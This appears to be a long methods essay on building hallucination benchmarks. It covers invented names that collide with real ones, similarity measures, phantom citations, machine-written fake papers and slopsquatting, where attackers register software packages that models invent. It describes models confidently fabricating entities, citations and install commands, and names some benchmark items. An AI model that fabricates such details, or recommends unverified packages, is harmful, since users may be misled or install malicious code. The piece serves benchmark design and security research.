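"Battle for Wagner", one of Jung and Gonen's invented entities, is too close to the 1863 Battle of Fort Wagner to keep. Their program recombines pieces of real names, and the most likely source of "Wagner" is the First and Second Battles of Fort Wagner. The program also seems to have used "Battle of Fort" as a pattern, since it produced "Hama Battle of Fort". It could therefore have produced "Battle of Fort Wagner". The exact-match search would have removed that name, but it did not remove "Battle for Wagner".

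"Ava Tropical depression" has the same flaw, since it only reorders the words a weather service might use for the remains of Cyclone Ava. "Octave of Florian", one of the invented holidays, is also doubtful. An octave is an eight-day celebration of a religious feast. Until 1955, Catholic churches kept one for their patron saint, so churches dedicated to St Florian would have had an octave of Florian.

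"Levamisole dermatitis" isn't a standard diagnosis, but levamisole does cause skin damage, which doctors usually call levamisole-induced vasculitis. Drug dealers have often diluted cocaine with levamisole, and since about 2010 medical journals have published many reports of users with purple or dying skin, typically on the ears. The two names aren't synonyms, because dermatitis is inflammation of the skin and vasculitis is inflammation of the blood vessels. But a reply about these cases would still be true and useful, so this item should be removed too.

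The invented term "hemophilia lymphoma" is also close to something real. Thousands of people with haemophilia caught HIV from blood products in the 1980s, and HIV raises the risk of lymphoma, so researchers have studied lymphoma in these patients. The number of other medical phrases with this problem matters a lot for the benchmark, because 28,347 of its 36,901 invented terms (77%) come from a single list of medical terms.

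Other invented names remain usable despite a match. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* uses "Professor Eleanor Vance of the Zurich Institute for Theoretical Biology", who shares her name with a character in *The Haunting of Hill House*. That character has spent years nursing her mother and holds no academic post, so the two can be told apart as long as the question gives the title and the institute.

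The same test's "1887 Copenhagen Accords" resemble the real Copenhagen Accord, a climate agreement from 2009, but the date rules it out.

Two of the made-up names that Dies and colleagues give as examples match or nearly match real names. "Norminsk", a city, is two letters away from Norilsk in Siberia. "Alumil", a medicine, is also the name of a large Greek aluminium company. The researchers checked such names using databases, a language model and a web search, so they either allowed names shared with a different kind of entity or missed the company. The shared name does no harm here, because the statement says that Alumil treats a disease.

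### What a model can do with a near-homonym

Suppose someone asks what the Battle for Wagner was. A model trained on text about Fort Wagner could reply, "You may mean the Battle of Fort Wagner, which took place in July 1863." It could also reply, "The Battle for Wagner took place in July 1863." Both replies give the same facts, but only the first corrects the name.

When Jung and Gonen sorted replies by type, they counted a reply as an abstention if it assumed a typo, a misspelling or a confusion with another name and then described the alternative. They counted a reply that made the switch silently as a hallucination, because it treats the invented name as real. The judge that produces their published rates has less precise instructions, which also accept a reply that answers a revised version of the question. A silent answer about Fort Wagner arguably does this, so the judge's verdict may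 vary from one reply to the next.

Whether the silent reply is a mistake depends on the person asking. A viewer who half remembers the film *Glory*, which ends with the assault on Fort Wagner, wants to read about the 1863 battle and loses little if the reply doesn't correct the name. A student who found the name in an unreliable essay and wants to know whether the event happened gets a false confirmation. With medicines, a silent substitution can injure people, because a nurse who misspells the name of one drug may get the dose of another with no sign of the error.

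The open correction helps all three people and adds one short clause, so testers should want models to give it. It doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, as Jung and Gonen found in their sample of abstentions.

A model may also respond to a phrase such as "levamisole dermatitis" by guessing its meaning from the individual words. Jung and Gonen count this as an abstention when the reply presents it as a guess. For example, "This would presumably be a skin inflammation that levamisole causes" counts, but the same sentence without "presumably" probably doesn't, though it is just as true.

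Testers can score such items fairly if they record the real neighbour next to each one. The judge can then decide whether a reply names the neighbour openly, describes it without saying so, or describes something that matches nothing real. Only the last is plain fabrication. If a reply is too short to classify, a follow-up question such as "Which war was this in?" will often show which kind it is.

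### Measuring closeness

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one name into another. A change is an insertion, a deletion or a substitution. Here is Storyhouse turning into Ztoryhome, with capitals ignored:

| Storyhouse | s | t | o | r | y | h | o | u | s | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ztoryhome | z | t | o | r | y | h | o | m | – | e |
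| Cost | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Changing Storyhouse to Ztoryhome takes a minimum of three single-letter edits. Ztoryhome contains a "z" and an "m" that Storyhouse lacks, and each requires a separate insertion or substitution. Ztoryhome is also one letter shorter, which requires at least one deletion.

A program finds the distance by working through the two names from left to right. Let $d_{i,j}$ be the distance between the first $i$ letters of one name and the first $j$ letters of the other, with $d_{i,0}=i$ and $d_{0,j}=j$. Then

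$$d_{i,j} = \min\left\{\, d_{i-1,j}+1,\;\; d_{i,j-1}+1,\;\; d_{i-1,j-1}+[a_i \neq b_j] \,\right\}$$

where the last bracket is 1 if the two letters differ and 0 if they match. Three changes mean more in a short name than in a long one, so testers usually divide by the length of the longer name. The similarity of Storyhouse and Ztoryhome is $1 - 3/10$, or 70%.

Soundex is the oldest common method for matching names by sound, and archivists use it to find surnames with uncertain spelling. It keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and the letters h, w and y, and replaces the remaining consonants with digits. Similar sounds share a digit, so c, s and x all become 2. The code stops after three digits, with zeros added if there are fewer.

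| Pair | Edits | Similarity of spelling | Soundex codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storyhouse, Storehouse | 1 | 90% | S362, S362 |
| Norminsk, Norilsk | 2 | 75% | N655, N642 |
| Storyhouse, Ztoryhome | 3 | 70% | S362, Z365 |
| Chumley, Cholmondeley | 6 | 50% | C540, C455 |
| Losec, Lasix | 3 | 40% | L220, L220 |

Neither measure is enough alone. Soundex catches Losec and Lasix, which have little spelling in common, but misses Ztoryhome because it always keeps a name's first letter. Both measures do badly on Cholmondeley because its spelling is a poor guide to its pronunciation, and Soundex works from the spelling. A better phonetic check would use a pronouncing dictionary, but such dictionaries cover few rare names.

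Edit distance works well for names of several words if the words stay in the same order. "Battle for Wagner" is four insertions away from "Battle of Fort Wagner", so the two are 81% similar. If Jung and Gonen had compared each invented event with the real names they started from, a threshold of 80% would have flagged it. For names with reordered words, such as "Ava Tropical depression", testers can sort the words alphabetically before comparing.

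A program can search a corpus for all 536 strings that are one edit away from Storyhouse, but more than 100,000 strings are two edits away, and nearly all of them are nonsense. It is therefore more practical to collect a list of real names of the right kind, such as event titles from Wikipedia, and calculate the distance from Storyhouse to each.

Neither spelling nor sound connects "levamisole dermatitis" with levamisole-induced vasculitis. For this, testers need a measure of meaning. An embedding model turns a phrase into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that phrases used in similar ways get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

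$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A value near 1 means that the phrases are used alike. But many phrases that merely share a topic, such as the names of two battles in the same war, also have values near 1, so a fixed threshold would throw out good items along with bad ones. The values work better for finding possible matches. For each invented phrase, the program lists the five closest real terms, and a person who knows the field decides whether the phrase describes any of them.

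### Drug names and film scripts

When a company proposes a brand name for a medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide whether it is too similar to an existing name. Its program, POCA (Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis), scores how similar the proposed name is to existing ones in spelling and in sound, then combines the two scores. Under FDA guidance from 2020, a pair is highly similar at 70% or more, moderately similar from 55% to 69%, and of low similarity at 54% or less.

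The FDA scores drug names on sound as well as spelling, and Losec shows why. Pharmacists confused it with Lasix, a drug that makes the body shed water, although the two names are only 40% similar in spelling. The manufacturer changed the American name to Prilosec in 1990.

For a moderately similar pair of drug names, reviewers consider the similarity score but also check whether the two products come in overlapping strengths or doses, because that makes a mix-up more likely to go unnoticed. The equivalent check for an invented item is whether the real item with a similar name fits the description in the question.

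The FDA's numbers don't apply to language models, because they concern people who read prescriptions and take orders by telephone. Testers can find a threshold for models by taking 200 real names that a model knows, changing one, two, three or four letters, and counting how often the model still answers about the original. If it usually does so after one or two changes but rarely after three or four, any invented name within two letters of a well-known real one should be checked more closely. The result will differ between models, so the threshold should come from the most capable one in the test.

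Film producers also check names, but to avoid lawsuits. Before filming, a researcher lists every named person, business, product, address and telephone number in the script and looks for real matches. For a character, the search covers people with the same job in the same place, so if the script has a corrupt surgeon in Boston, the researcher checks surgeons in Boston. If no surgeon there has the character's name, the researcher clears it. A name that many of them share is often acceptable too, because none of them could easily claim to be the character. If only one surgeon has the name, it is risky and is usually changed.

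This practice works well for invented people because it checks the name and description together. The exception is a common name without a description, which may be safe in a film but not in a test.

A description can also identify someone under a different name. In 1934 Princess Irina Yusupov won £25,000 from MGM over a film about Rasputin, although the character she sued over was called Princess Natasha. The court accepted that people would recognise her from the story.

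*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaces the names, numbers and dates in 100 Wikipedia passages with invented ones to test whether models reason from the text or rely on memory. In one passage, a country forms a short-lived commonwealth after its liberation and loses it during a conflict, after which "Tarvien Molquesp" forms a semi-presidential system. Anyone who knows French history will think of the Fourth Republic, the Algerian War and Charles de Gaulle. The paper softens some phrases that point to one real person, such as "the greatest sprinter", but a whole story is harder to disguise. Testers who write long descriptions should also search for the description without the name.

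### Invented terms in surveys

Survey researchers have long asked people about things that don't exist, called foils, to find out who exaggerates their knowledge. In 2012 PISA, the international study of 15-year-olds' school skills, asked pupils how well they knew 16 mathematical terms. Three were foils: "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction".

"Proper number" is the weakest of the three. Pupils learn about proper fractions, and some learn about proper divisors and prime numbers, so a pupil who claims to know proper numbers well may be confusing them with one of these rather than boasting. "Subjunctive scaling" borrows a word from grammar and resembles no school topic, so a claim to know it is better evidence of exaggeration.

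Translating a foil can turn it into a real term. The Chinese for "proper fraction" is 真分数, and a translator who formed the foil "proper number" in the same way would get 真数, the standard term for the number whose logarithm one takes. A pupil who has studied logarithms would be right to recognise it. The same can happen in tests of language models when researchers translate invented items by machine and check only the English originals.

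The psychologists Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning ran similar experiments in the United States. Their foils included a financial term, "fixed-rate deduction", and a town, Cashmere, Oregon. Cashmere is a real town in the neighbouring state of Washington, and British tax law has a chapter on "deductions allowable at a fixed rate". People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance claimed to know the invented financial terms more often. They were probably mostly exaggerating, but people who know more finance also have more real terms to confuse with the foils. A language model that has read more likewise has more real names to confuse with invented ones.

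If far more survey respondents claim to know one foil than the others, that foil probably resembles something real. Testers can check their existing results in a similar way. When several models give the same details about an invented item, testers should search for those details, because independent fabrications rarely agree.

### Keep, change or drop

Testers can do four things with an item that has a close real neighbour.

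Dropping an item whose name is close to something real is quick and removes all doubt about that item. But if testers drop every such item, they change the kinds of names the test contains.

If an invented entity's name is too close to something real, test writers can rename it and keep the question and the topic. They need to repeat all the searches for the new name, since it may have the same problem. Changing a single letter is rarely enough, because a model may still read the new name as the old one.

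A test writer can keep such a name by adding a detail that rules out the real entity. "What was the Battle for Wagner in the Franco-Prussian War?" can't refer to an attack in South Carolina, so a model that describes the 1863 assault has ignored part of the question. But, as with Article 120 of the GDPR, a model that knows the full list of that war's battles can reject the item from the list alone. The detail also makes the item partly a test of careful reading.

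The last option is to keep the close items and report them separately, with the three outcomes described above. This gives the most information because it shows whether a model corrects names openly. It also takes the most work, since somebody has to identify the neighbour for every item and the judge needs a different prompt, but this is manageable for about 50 items.

### The cost of rejecting too much

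Tighidet and colleagues chose the strictest form of the first option. They told Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed the names, to avoid anything that appears on Wikipedia or in a web search. It also had to avoid ordinary first names, surnames and place names, and small edits of these or of famous names. The instructions forbade endings such as "-ton", "-bridge" and "-wick" if the result looked like the name of a real town or family, and real roots with only a suffix such as "-ian" added. The examples of names to reject include Lucien, Margaux and Redwick, which might have been useful in a test of fabrication.

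The instructions ask for names that are plausible "while still looking clearly invented", but the resulting names, such as Velanthor, the Telvoran Conflict and Tarvien Molquesp, look more invented than plausible. That does little harm in *MemoReason*, where the models answer from a document and don't need to judge whether its names are real. In a test of fabrication, a name that looks invented reveals that the model should abstain. A model can abstain on Tarvien Molquesp because the name resembles those in fantasy novels, and then describe a nonexistent Lucien Margaux in detail.

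Jung and Gonen's results suggest that this effect could be large. Most of their invented medical terms combine real words, such as "levamisole dermatitis" or "myelopathy carcinomas". A smaller group, built from a list of drugs and conditions, contains coined words such as Clutterine and Airsicol. The table shows the percentage of answers that treated a term as real when models were asked what it meant.

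| Model | Phrases like "levamisole dermatitis" | Phrases like "myelopathy carcinomas" | Words like "Clutterine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.43 | 38.19 | 7.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.83 | 69.37 | 24.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13.01 | 22.88 | 4.97 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10.99 | 17.90 | 5.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.39 | 46.56 | 17.22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.86 | 86.90 | 73.18 |

All six models were more cautious about the coined words than about the phrases, in most cases by a factor of about two or more. This is probably both because the coined words look invented and because the phrases often describe something real or have an obvious meaning, so the models have something true to say. The rates alone can't show how much each contributes. A doctor could mark the phrases in a sample that describe a real condition, and the testers could then compare the rates on the remaining phrases with those on the coined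 words.

Unfamiliar names can also affect models for reasons unrelated to whether the named things exist. Tighidet and colleagues found that replacing only the names in questions, without changing the answers, lowered the accuracy of one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, from 58.25% to 54.47%. Two other models showed smaller drops that could be due to chance.

Rejecting too many names can distort a test more than rejecting too few. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 candidate names closely resemble a real name, and that 20 of these 300 are true collisions. A model answers 20% of questions about the 280 close names that are really invented, 5% about the 700 other names, and 90% about the collisions. Its true fabrication rate over the 980 invented names is 9.3%. Testers who keep every name measure 10.9%, and testers who drop all 300 close names measure 5.0%. Dropping the close names removes every collision,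 but the error is more than twice as large and makes the model look better than it is.

The 5.0% figure is correct for names that resemble nothing real. But people who misremember a name, or copy one from an unreliable source, mostly ask about names that do resemble something real, so a test meant to help them needs such names. Reviewing the 300 names by hand, at five minutes each, would take 25 hours. It would find most of the 20 collisions and keep the other 280 names.

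Testers can also measure how invented their names look by mixing them with an equal number of real but obscure names of the same kind and asking people to sort the real names from the invented ones without looking anything up. If people do much better than chance, the invented names are too easy to spot. Sorting is probably more reliable than asking for a score. Jung and Gonen had two people rate plausibility from 1 to 5, and the invented terms averaged 3.89 against 3.50 for rare real ones. But the two raters hardly agreed about the terms (a kappa of 0.056, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so the averages are weak evidence of whether the terms would pass for real.

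## Web pages and records written by language models

A search can also return a page about something that doesn't exist. People publish websites, novels, customer reviews and papers that language models wrote, with the invented names left in. A tester who takes such a page as proof that the entity exists will discard a good test item. This is most likely to happen with names that a language model suggested, because models tend to suggest the same names repeatedly.

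### The names that models reuse

Michał Brzozowski and Neo Christopher Chung measured this habit in *The Ghost Couple*. They gave nine versions of Claude 30 prompts asking for one fictional expert, 30 asking for two and 30 asking for three, then counted the names in the replies. They also gave all three sets to one Gemini model, and the first set to ten versions of GPT, some of which also got the second. The table gives some of the results.

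| Model | Favourite name | Share of replies when asked for one expert | Share of replies with the usual pair when asked for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Elena Vasquez | 66% | 23% (with Marcus Chen) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Elena Vasquez | 30% | 20% (with Marcus Chen) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Elena Vasquez | 30% | 3% (with Marcus Chen) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Elena Vasquez | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Aris Thorne | 93% | 37% (with Lena Petrova) |
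| GPT, highest rate | Elara Voss | 23% | no regular partner |

Marcus Chen rarely appeared alone (at most 6% of replies), but Claude Sonnet 4 used him in 30% of its pairs. Brzozowski and Chung argue that the names appear together far more often than chance would produce, though this is clearer for some models than others. Sonnet 4 used Vasquez in 60% of its pairs, so if it chose the names independently, both would appear in 18% of replies. The measured 23% is only one or two replies more. Brzozowski and Chung also think that Anthropic deliberately suppressed the names in later versions, but a change in the training data could also explain the decline.

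They then searched Google for the names and found hundreds of pages. Most of their queries contained the names, so the counts don't measure how common such pages are, but the pages show where the names appear. An older Spanish-language site about volcanoes had gained a team page that listed Dr Elena Vasquez and Dr Marcus Chen as its experts. A Toronto therapy practice listed a social worker called Elena Vasquez, with portraits from a stock photography site. A writer with 88 books on Amazon used the pair as recurring heroes. A ready-made website component had Elena Vasquez as a placeholder reviewer, so anyone who forgot to replace the sample text would publish her name without using a language model.

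The names have also reached ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers, where Brzozowski and Chung found 436 publication records. One profile, verified through a university email address, listed 35 papers on subjects from oil refineries to farming advice, including one with Elena Vasquez and Aris Thorne as joint authors. Pages that combined two of the surnames the models use most became much more common from December 2025 and peaked at 62 in April 2026. Pages with comparable surnames, such as Ramirez and Liu, stayed between 2 and 11 a month. The searches for the comparison names covered fewer pages of results, which could explain some of the gap but hardly the sudden rise.

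Brzozowski and Chung stress that real people called Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen exist. They claim only to have found nobody with the name in the stated field at the stated institution. They can't rule out that some of the names belong to real researchers who appeared in the models' training data.

### Papers with real DOIs

Zenodo is an open repository run by CERN, the European physics laboratory. Anyone can upload a paper and get a real DOI, which Zenodo registers with DataCite. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo for two journal titles from their earlier searches, *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*, and got 1,661 records. Six were genuine papers with a publisher's DOI. The other 1,655 had only Zenodo DOIs and listed publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but DataCite had registered 99% of those DOIs in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most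 frequent author, with 77 papers, although the search hadn't included her name.

The gap between the dates would prove little by itself, because a researcher who uploads a 2021 paper in 2026 is right to enter 2021. The gap is much stronger evidence when over 1,600 papers are uploaded within two months and none links to a publisher's version.

Brzozowski and Chung call both journals nonexistent because neither title has an exact match in Crossref. This is doubtful for one of them, because Scopus lists a real Chinese journal, *Gongneng Cailiao*, whose English title is "Journal of Functional Materials". A website that publishes papers under the English title uses the Chinese journal's ISSN, the eight-digit code that identifies a periodical. The site is probably an imitation, so its papers can be fake even though the journal is real.

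Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 records by May 2026. But any database that collects DataCite's records can include them, as can OpenAlex's optional expansion. A tester who uses the expansion to catch obscure papers may also find these records.

### References that exist only because others cite them

A paper that nobody wrote can gain an entry in a scholarly index, and this happened long before language models. Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017) describes how Pieter Kroonenberg, a statistician in Leiden, looked for "The art of writing a scientific article" and found that neither the article nor its journal existed. The publisher Elsevier had invented the reference to show authors its preferred format. Web of Science, a commercial citation index, listed almost 400 citations to it, mostly from conference papers whose authors had apparently left the sample text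 in.

In December 2025 Ben Williamson, an education researcher who edits a journal, received a manuscript citing a 2021 paper under his name, "Education governance and datafication", that he had never written. As he recounts in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), a web search turned up the same title with a different journal, a different year and a co-author. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, found that Google Scholar listed 43 citations to the paper.

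According to Tay, a librarian, when Google Scholar can't match a reference to a document, it may create an entry marked "[CITATION]" from the reference alone. These entries are useful for real works that aren't online, but invented papers get them too. Other authors then find the entry and cite the paper, which raises its citation count. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar don't appear to create such entries, so they are safer places to check an invented title.

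The origin of the Williamson reference is uncertain. Some papers that cite it are dated 2019 and 2021, which would point to human error, but Tay notes that they come from poor sources whose dates may be wrong. Digital Humanities Now's summary of *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* describes the reference as a predictable combination of real authors, journals and keywords. If so, a tester who asks a model to invent a paper on education policy could easily get the same title.

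Zhao and colleagues estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025, and about 85% of those in biology preprints remained in the published versions. They also found that the share of references with a Google Scholar entry but no findable publication has risen steeply since 2024. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) gives the example of a paper supposedly from a 2024 computational linguistics conference that Google Scholar lists but that isn't among the conference's publications.

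Zhao and colleagues accepted a citation-only entry as evidence of a real work only if it had at least three citations, so that a single bad bibliography would not be enough (*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*). The Williamson paper would pass easily. The rule suits a study in which undercounting fabrications is better than overcounting them, but a tester who used it would throw out good test items. A stricter rule could reject real works. For example, *GhostCite* (2026) reports a paper on detecting hardware tampering that appears only in citation records, always cited by the same group of researchers, and suggests that it may be an internal document that outsiders can't read.

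### AI answers about invented phrases

Search engines now also write text of their own. On 23 April 2025 Simon Willison, a software developer, made up the phrase "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and searched Google for it with the word "meaning" added. The AI Overview, an answer that a language model writes above the ordinary results, explained it as meaning that good intentions can't stop a disaster. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reports that an Overview explained "You can't lick a badger twice" as meaning that nobody falls for the same trick again.

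Android Authority repeated the test with phrases it had made up. The page with the AI answer also showed a notice that Google had found no results for the exact phrase. Testers should therefore ignore the AI answer and rely on the ordinary results. A script that saves the whole results page needs to remove the AI answer before searching for the name, because the answer will usually repeat it.

A chat assistant with web search can mistake a citation of a paper for evidence that the paper exists. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the Williamson paper, it replied that the paper existed and gave as its source a web page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes recognised that the paper was fake, but only when it found a social media post about it.

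### What a false hit costs

Suppose a model suggests 200 invented researchers, and a search finds something for 40 of them. Ten are real people who fit the description, and the other 30 exist only on machine-written pages. Dropping all 40 wastes 30 good items, but these are easy to replace. Counting all 40 as real people is a more serious error because it inflates the estimate of how many real people the search missed. If the search finds 80% of real people, the ten true matches imply that about 1.3% of the remaining 190 names belong to real people. A tester who counts all 40 as real would calculate 6.3% of the remaining 160. For a model that has a measured fabrication rate of 12% and answers 80% of questions about real people, the corrected rate would then be 7.5% instead of 11.1%.

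Published tests are exposed to this problem to different degrees. Jung and Gonen's program recombines pieces of real names, so it doesn't favour particular people. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* used experts invented by GPT-5.1 and checked them in Google Scholar, which includes fake authors and papers known only from citations. Testers who use a model to invent names can ask for the same kind of name 30 times in separate sessions and discard any that recur, because other users have probably received and published them too.

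### Judging a hit

These checks apply to any page or record that seems to match an invented item. Few hits need all of them.

1. Compare the page with the whole description. A page about a Marcus Chen who sells insurance has no bearing on an invented volcanologist.
2. Find out where each page got its information. Forty papers that copied one reference are a single source. An independent source had to deal with the thing itself, such as a university that employs the person or a newspaper that sent a reporter to the shop.
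3. Compare the registration date with the claimed date. DataCite and Crossref both publish the day on which they registered a DOI. A gap of several years is a reason to look further, especially if many similar records arrived in the same week.
4. Look up the journal and its publisher. The ISSN must belong to a journal with that title, in any language, and the paper must be in the table of contents of the issue that it names. The DOI should also lead somewhere. The imitation journal sites that Brzozowski and Chung found print DOIs that nobody has registered.
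5. Check the portraits. The address of an image may show that it comes from a stock library, and a reverse image search may find the same face under another name. Generated pictures often contain impossible details, like the quill that floats above a desk in one portrait of Elena Vasquez.
6. Look for a copy of the page from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The Internet Archive keeps dated copies of many pages. The age of the domain isn't enough, as the volcano site shows.
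7. Ask someone who would know, such as the university department, the journal's editor or the supposed author.

The author's name deserves less weight than it usually gets as evidence that a reference is real. Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers named in hallucinated references have published 68.8% more papers on average than those named in comparable real references. A fabricated reference therefore typically credits a title to a well-known expert in the right field. It may also be a garbled version of a real reference. Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that Google Scholar alerted Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, to a citation he didn't recognise, with a title resembling that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

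A suspicious page can still describe something real. Stock photographs on the therapy practice's site prove only that the pictures don't show the named staff, though Brzozowski and Chung treat them as unambiguous proof of fabrication. The owner of a real bookshop may let a chatbot write the website and leave the sample testimonials in. To conclude that something doesn't exist, testers need to check where it would have to appear if it were real, such as the register of therapists, and find nothing. *Testing Our Foundations* was similarly strict about references. If testers still can't tell, it's better to drop the item.

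### Keeping or dropping an item that has only machine-written traces

The decision depends on whether "nonexistent" means absent from the world or absent from the model's training data.

| What the search found | Absent from the world | Absent from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that all appeared after the model's training cutoff | Keep | Keep |
| Traces from before the cutoff, or of unknown date | Keep | Drop |
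| Pages that may describe something real | Drop | Drop |

Under the world standard, a model that describes Dr Vasquez's months on the rim of an African volcano is wrong even if it learned this from the volcano website, though repeating somebody else's fabrication is a different fault from making one up. Under the training-data standard, the same reply isn't a hallucination. Records can be backdated, so testers should use the registration date or the oldest archived copy to determine whether a trace appeared before the training cutoff.

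Nobody knows how much a few stray pages change a model's answers. In early 2024, Swedish researchers invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The supposed funders included the University of Fellowship of the Ring. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini still treated the disease as real. However, the chatbots may have found the pages through a web search rather than in their training data. Tay doubts that phantom references influence models through training, because each one is such a tiny part of the text, but knows of no study that has tested this.

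Testers can measure the effect of traces in their own set by turning off web search and comparing the fabrication rate on items that have traces with the rate on items that have none. If the two rates are close, keeping the items with traces barely changes the overall rate. If the model can search the web, any trace online on the day of the test can affect its answer, even one posted after the model's training cutoff.

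## Items that become real after the test set is built

A search can only show that a name was unused on the day of the search. A week later somebody may give a new company the same name, either by chance or after seeing the invented name online. The item then becomes a collision, although the testers made no mistake.

### New things that happen to take the name

Some new entities get their names in a fixed order, so an invented entity that uses one of the next names will almost certainly match a real one later. The US House of Representatives numbers its bills consecutively, so an invented bill numbered just above the latest one in the current Congress will probably be real within weeks. Weather services draw up lists of storm names years ahead, so a storm that hasn't formed may already have a name.

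For other kinds of entity, collisions happen by chance, and their likelihood depends partly on how many new entities appear each year. Britain has recently registered 800,000 to 900,000 companies a year. Taxonomists describe roughly 16,000 to 20,000 new species a year. *Into the rabbit hole*, a blog post from the security company Kaspersky, puts the number of new US book titles in 2025 at over four million, a third more than in 2024. About 3.5 million of those were self-published.

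These totals give only a rough idea of the risk to a particular name, because some names are far more popular than others. Suppose $n$ new things appear in a year, each with probability $q$ of taking the invented name and fitting its description. The chance that at least one does is about $1 - e^{-nq}$. With four million new books, a title that one author in a million would choose has a 98% chance of being taken within the year, while a title that one in a billion would choose has a 0.4% chance. Nobody knows $q$ for a particular name, and the description can change it a lot. For example, an invented novel "by Isabel Allende" doesn't become real when somebody else uses its title.

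Testers can get a better estimate from their own first check. Many registers give the date an entry was created, so testers can record that date for each candidate they reject as real, then count the matches that were less than a year old when checked. If 30 out of 10,000 candidate company names matched companies formed in the previous 12 months, names generated the same way become real at a rate of about 0.3% a year.

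### Software packages with names that models invented

People also adopt invented names on purpose, and the best evidence comes from software. A package is reusable code that programmers install by name from a register, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can add a package, and neither register reviews first uploads. Language models that write code sometimes tell the user to install a package that doesn't exist. If an attacker has since registered that name, the user installs the attacker's code. Security researchers have called this attack slopsquatting since 2025.

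*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of software packages that language models invent. For the study, 16 models wrote 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models didn't exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names. According to *Slopsquatting Meets Dependency Confusion* (2025), 43% of the invented packages appeared consistently when the same prompt was repeated, so attackers can predict many of them.

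Many of these names are like the ones testers make up. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, an article for the security company Aikido, Durnas reports that 38% of them combine two real names, as Jung and Gonen's program does. Another 8.7% of the invented Python packages turned out to be real JavaScript packages, so a tester who asks about an invented package should name the language and search both registers.

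Durnas describes three cases:

- In early 2024 Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent Python package called huggingface-cli. He registered the name with an empty package, which got more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the install command into the instructions for one of its own public projects.
- In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of Aikido registered react-codeshift, a blend of the real names jscodeshift and react-codemod. The name had first appeared in a set of 47 instruction files for coding agents, which a language model had written. By the time he found it, it had spread to 237 code repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. The package then got a couple of downloads a day, apparently from agents following the instructions.
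- A malicious npm package called unused-imports has a name that a model could easily produce by shortening the real eslint-plugin-unused-imports. It was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February. Durnas says that Aikido can't prove that the attacker chose the name because models suggest it.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often invented package names become real. He collected code from five models in April 2026 and found 2,282 names that didn't exist. By early November, 25 of them (1.1%) had been registered. That is about 2% a year, though with so few registrations the true rate could be between about 1.4% and 3.1%. Among the registered names that had never been published before, the median time to registration was 89 days. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware, and the publisher of another said it was reserving the name.

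On 30 April, Churilov accidentally published a list of the names that all five models had invented, and it stayed online for six months. This let him test whether publishing an invented name makes people register it. His main analysis compared these names with similar ones that only four of the models had invented. Nobody had registered any of the 87 published names in this comparison, against 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. This is mildly reassuring for testers who publish their items. But the study could only have detected a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%, and the archived copy of the list had been downloaded just 20 times, while a popular benchmark would attract far more attention.

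*Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of invented programming items, includes a request for help with a nonexistent npm package that loads settings from a file. The request fooled 16 of 17 models, one of which gave an install command, configuration options and a security tip. If somebody registers that name, the install command will work, and a judge who looks it up will find a real package. The rest of the answer will still be invented unless the new package does the same job. An empty placeholder would therefore spoil a question that only asks whether the package exists, but not one that describes what the package does.

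A lookup in a package registry shows definitively whether a name exists, but only at that moment. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) points out that a "not found" reply proves that a name leads nowhere, but that the check fails once an attacker has registered the name. Testers can reduce this risk by using names that outsiders can't register. On npm, a name such as @opentelemetry/auto belongs to a scope, the part before the slash, and only the scope's owner can publish under it. Churilov used only names of this kind for the examples in his latest version. The owner could still publish @opentelemetry/auto later.

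Packages can also stop existing. At least 23 of the names that the models suggested in April had belonged to malicious packages that the registers later removed. As with dissolved companies, a model may have read about these packages, so testers should also search security databases that list removed packages.

### A novel and a town

Invented books have a longer history of becoming real. In 1956 the American radio host Jean Shepherd asked his listeners to request a novel that didn't exist, *I, Libertine* by Frederick R. Ewing, at bookshops to mock the way bestseller lists were compiled. So many people asked for it that the publisher Ian Ballantine hired the novelist Theodore Sturgeon to write it, and it came out the same year.

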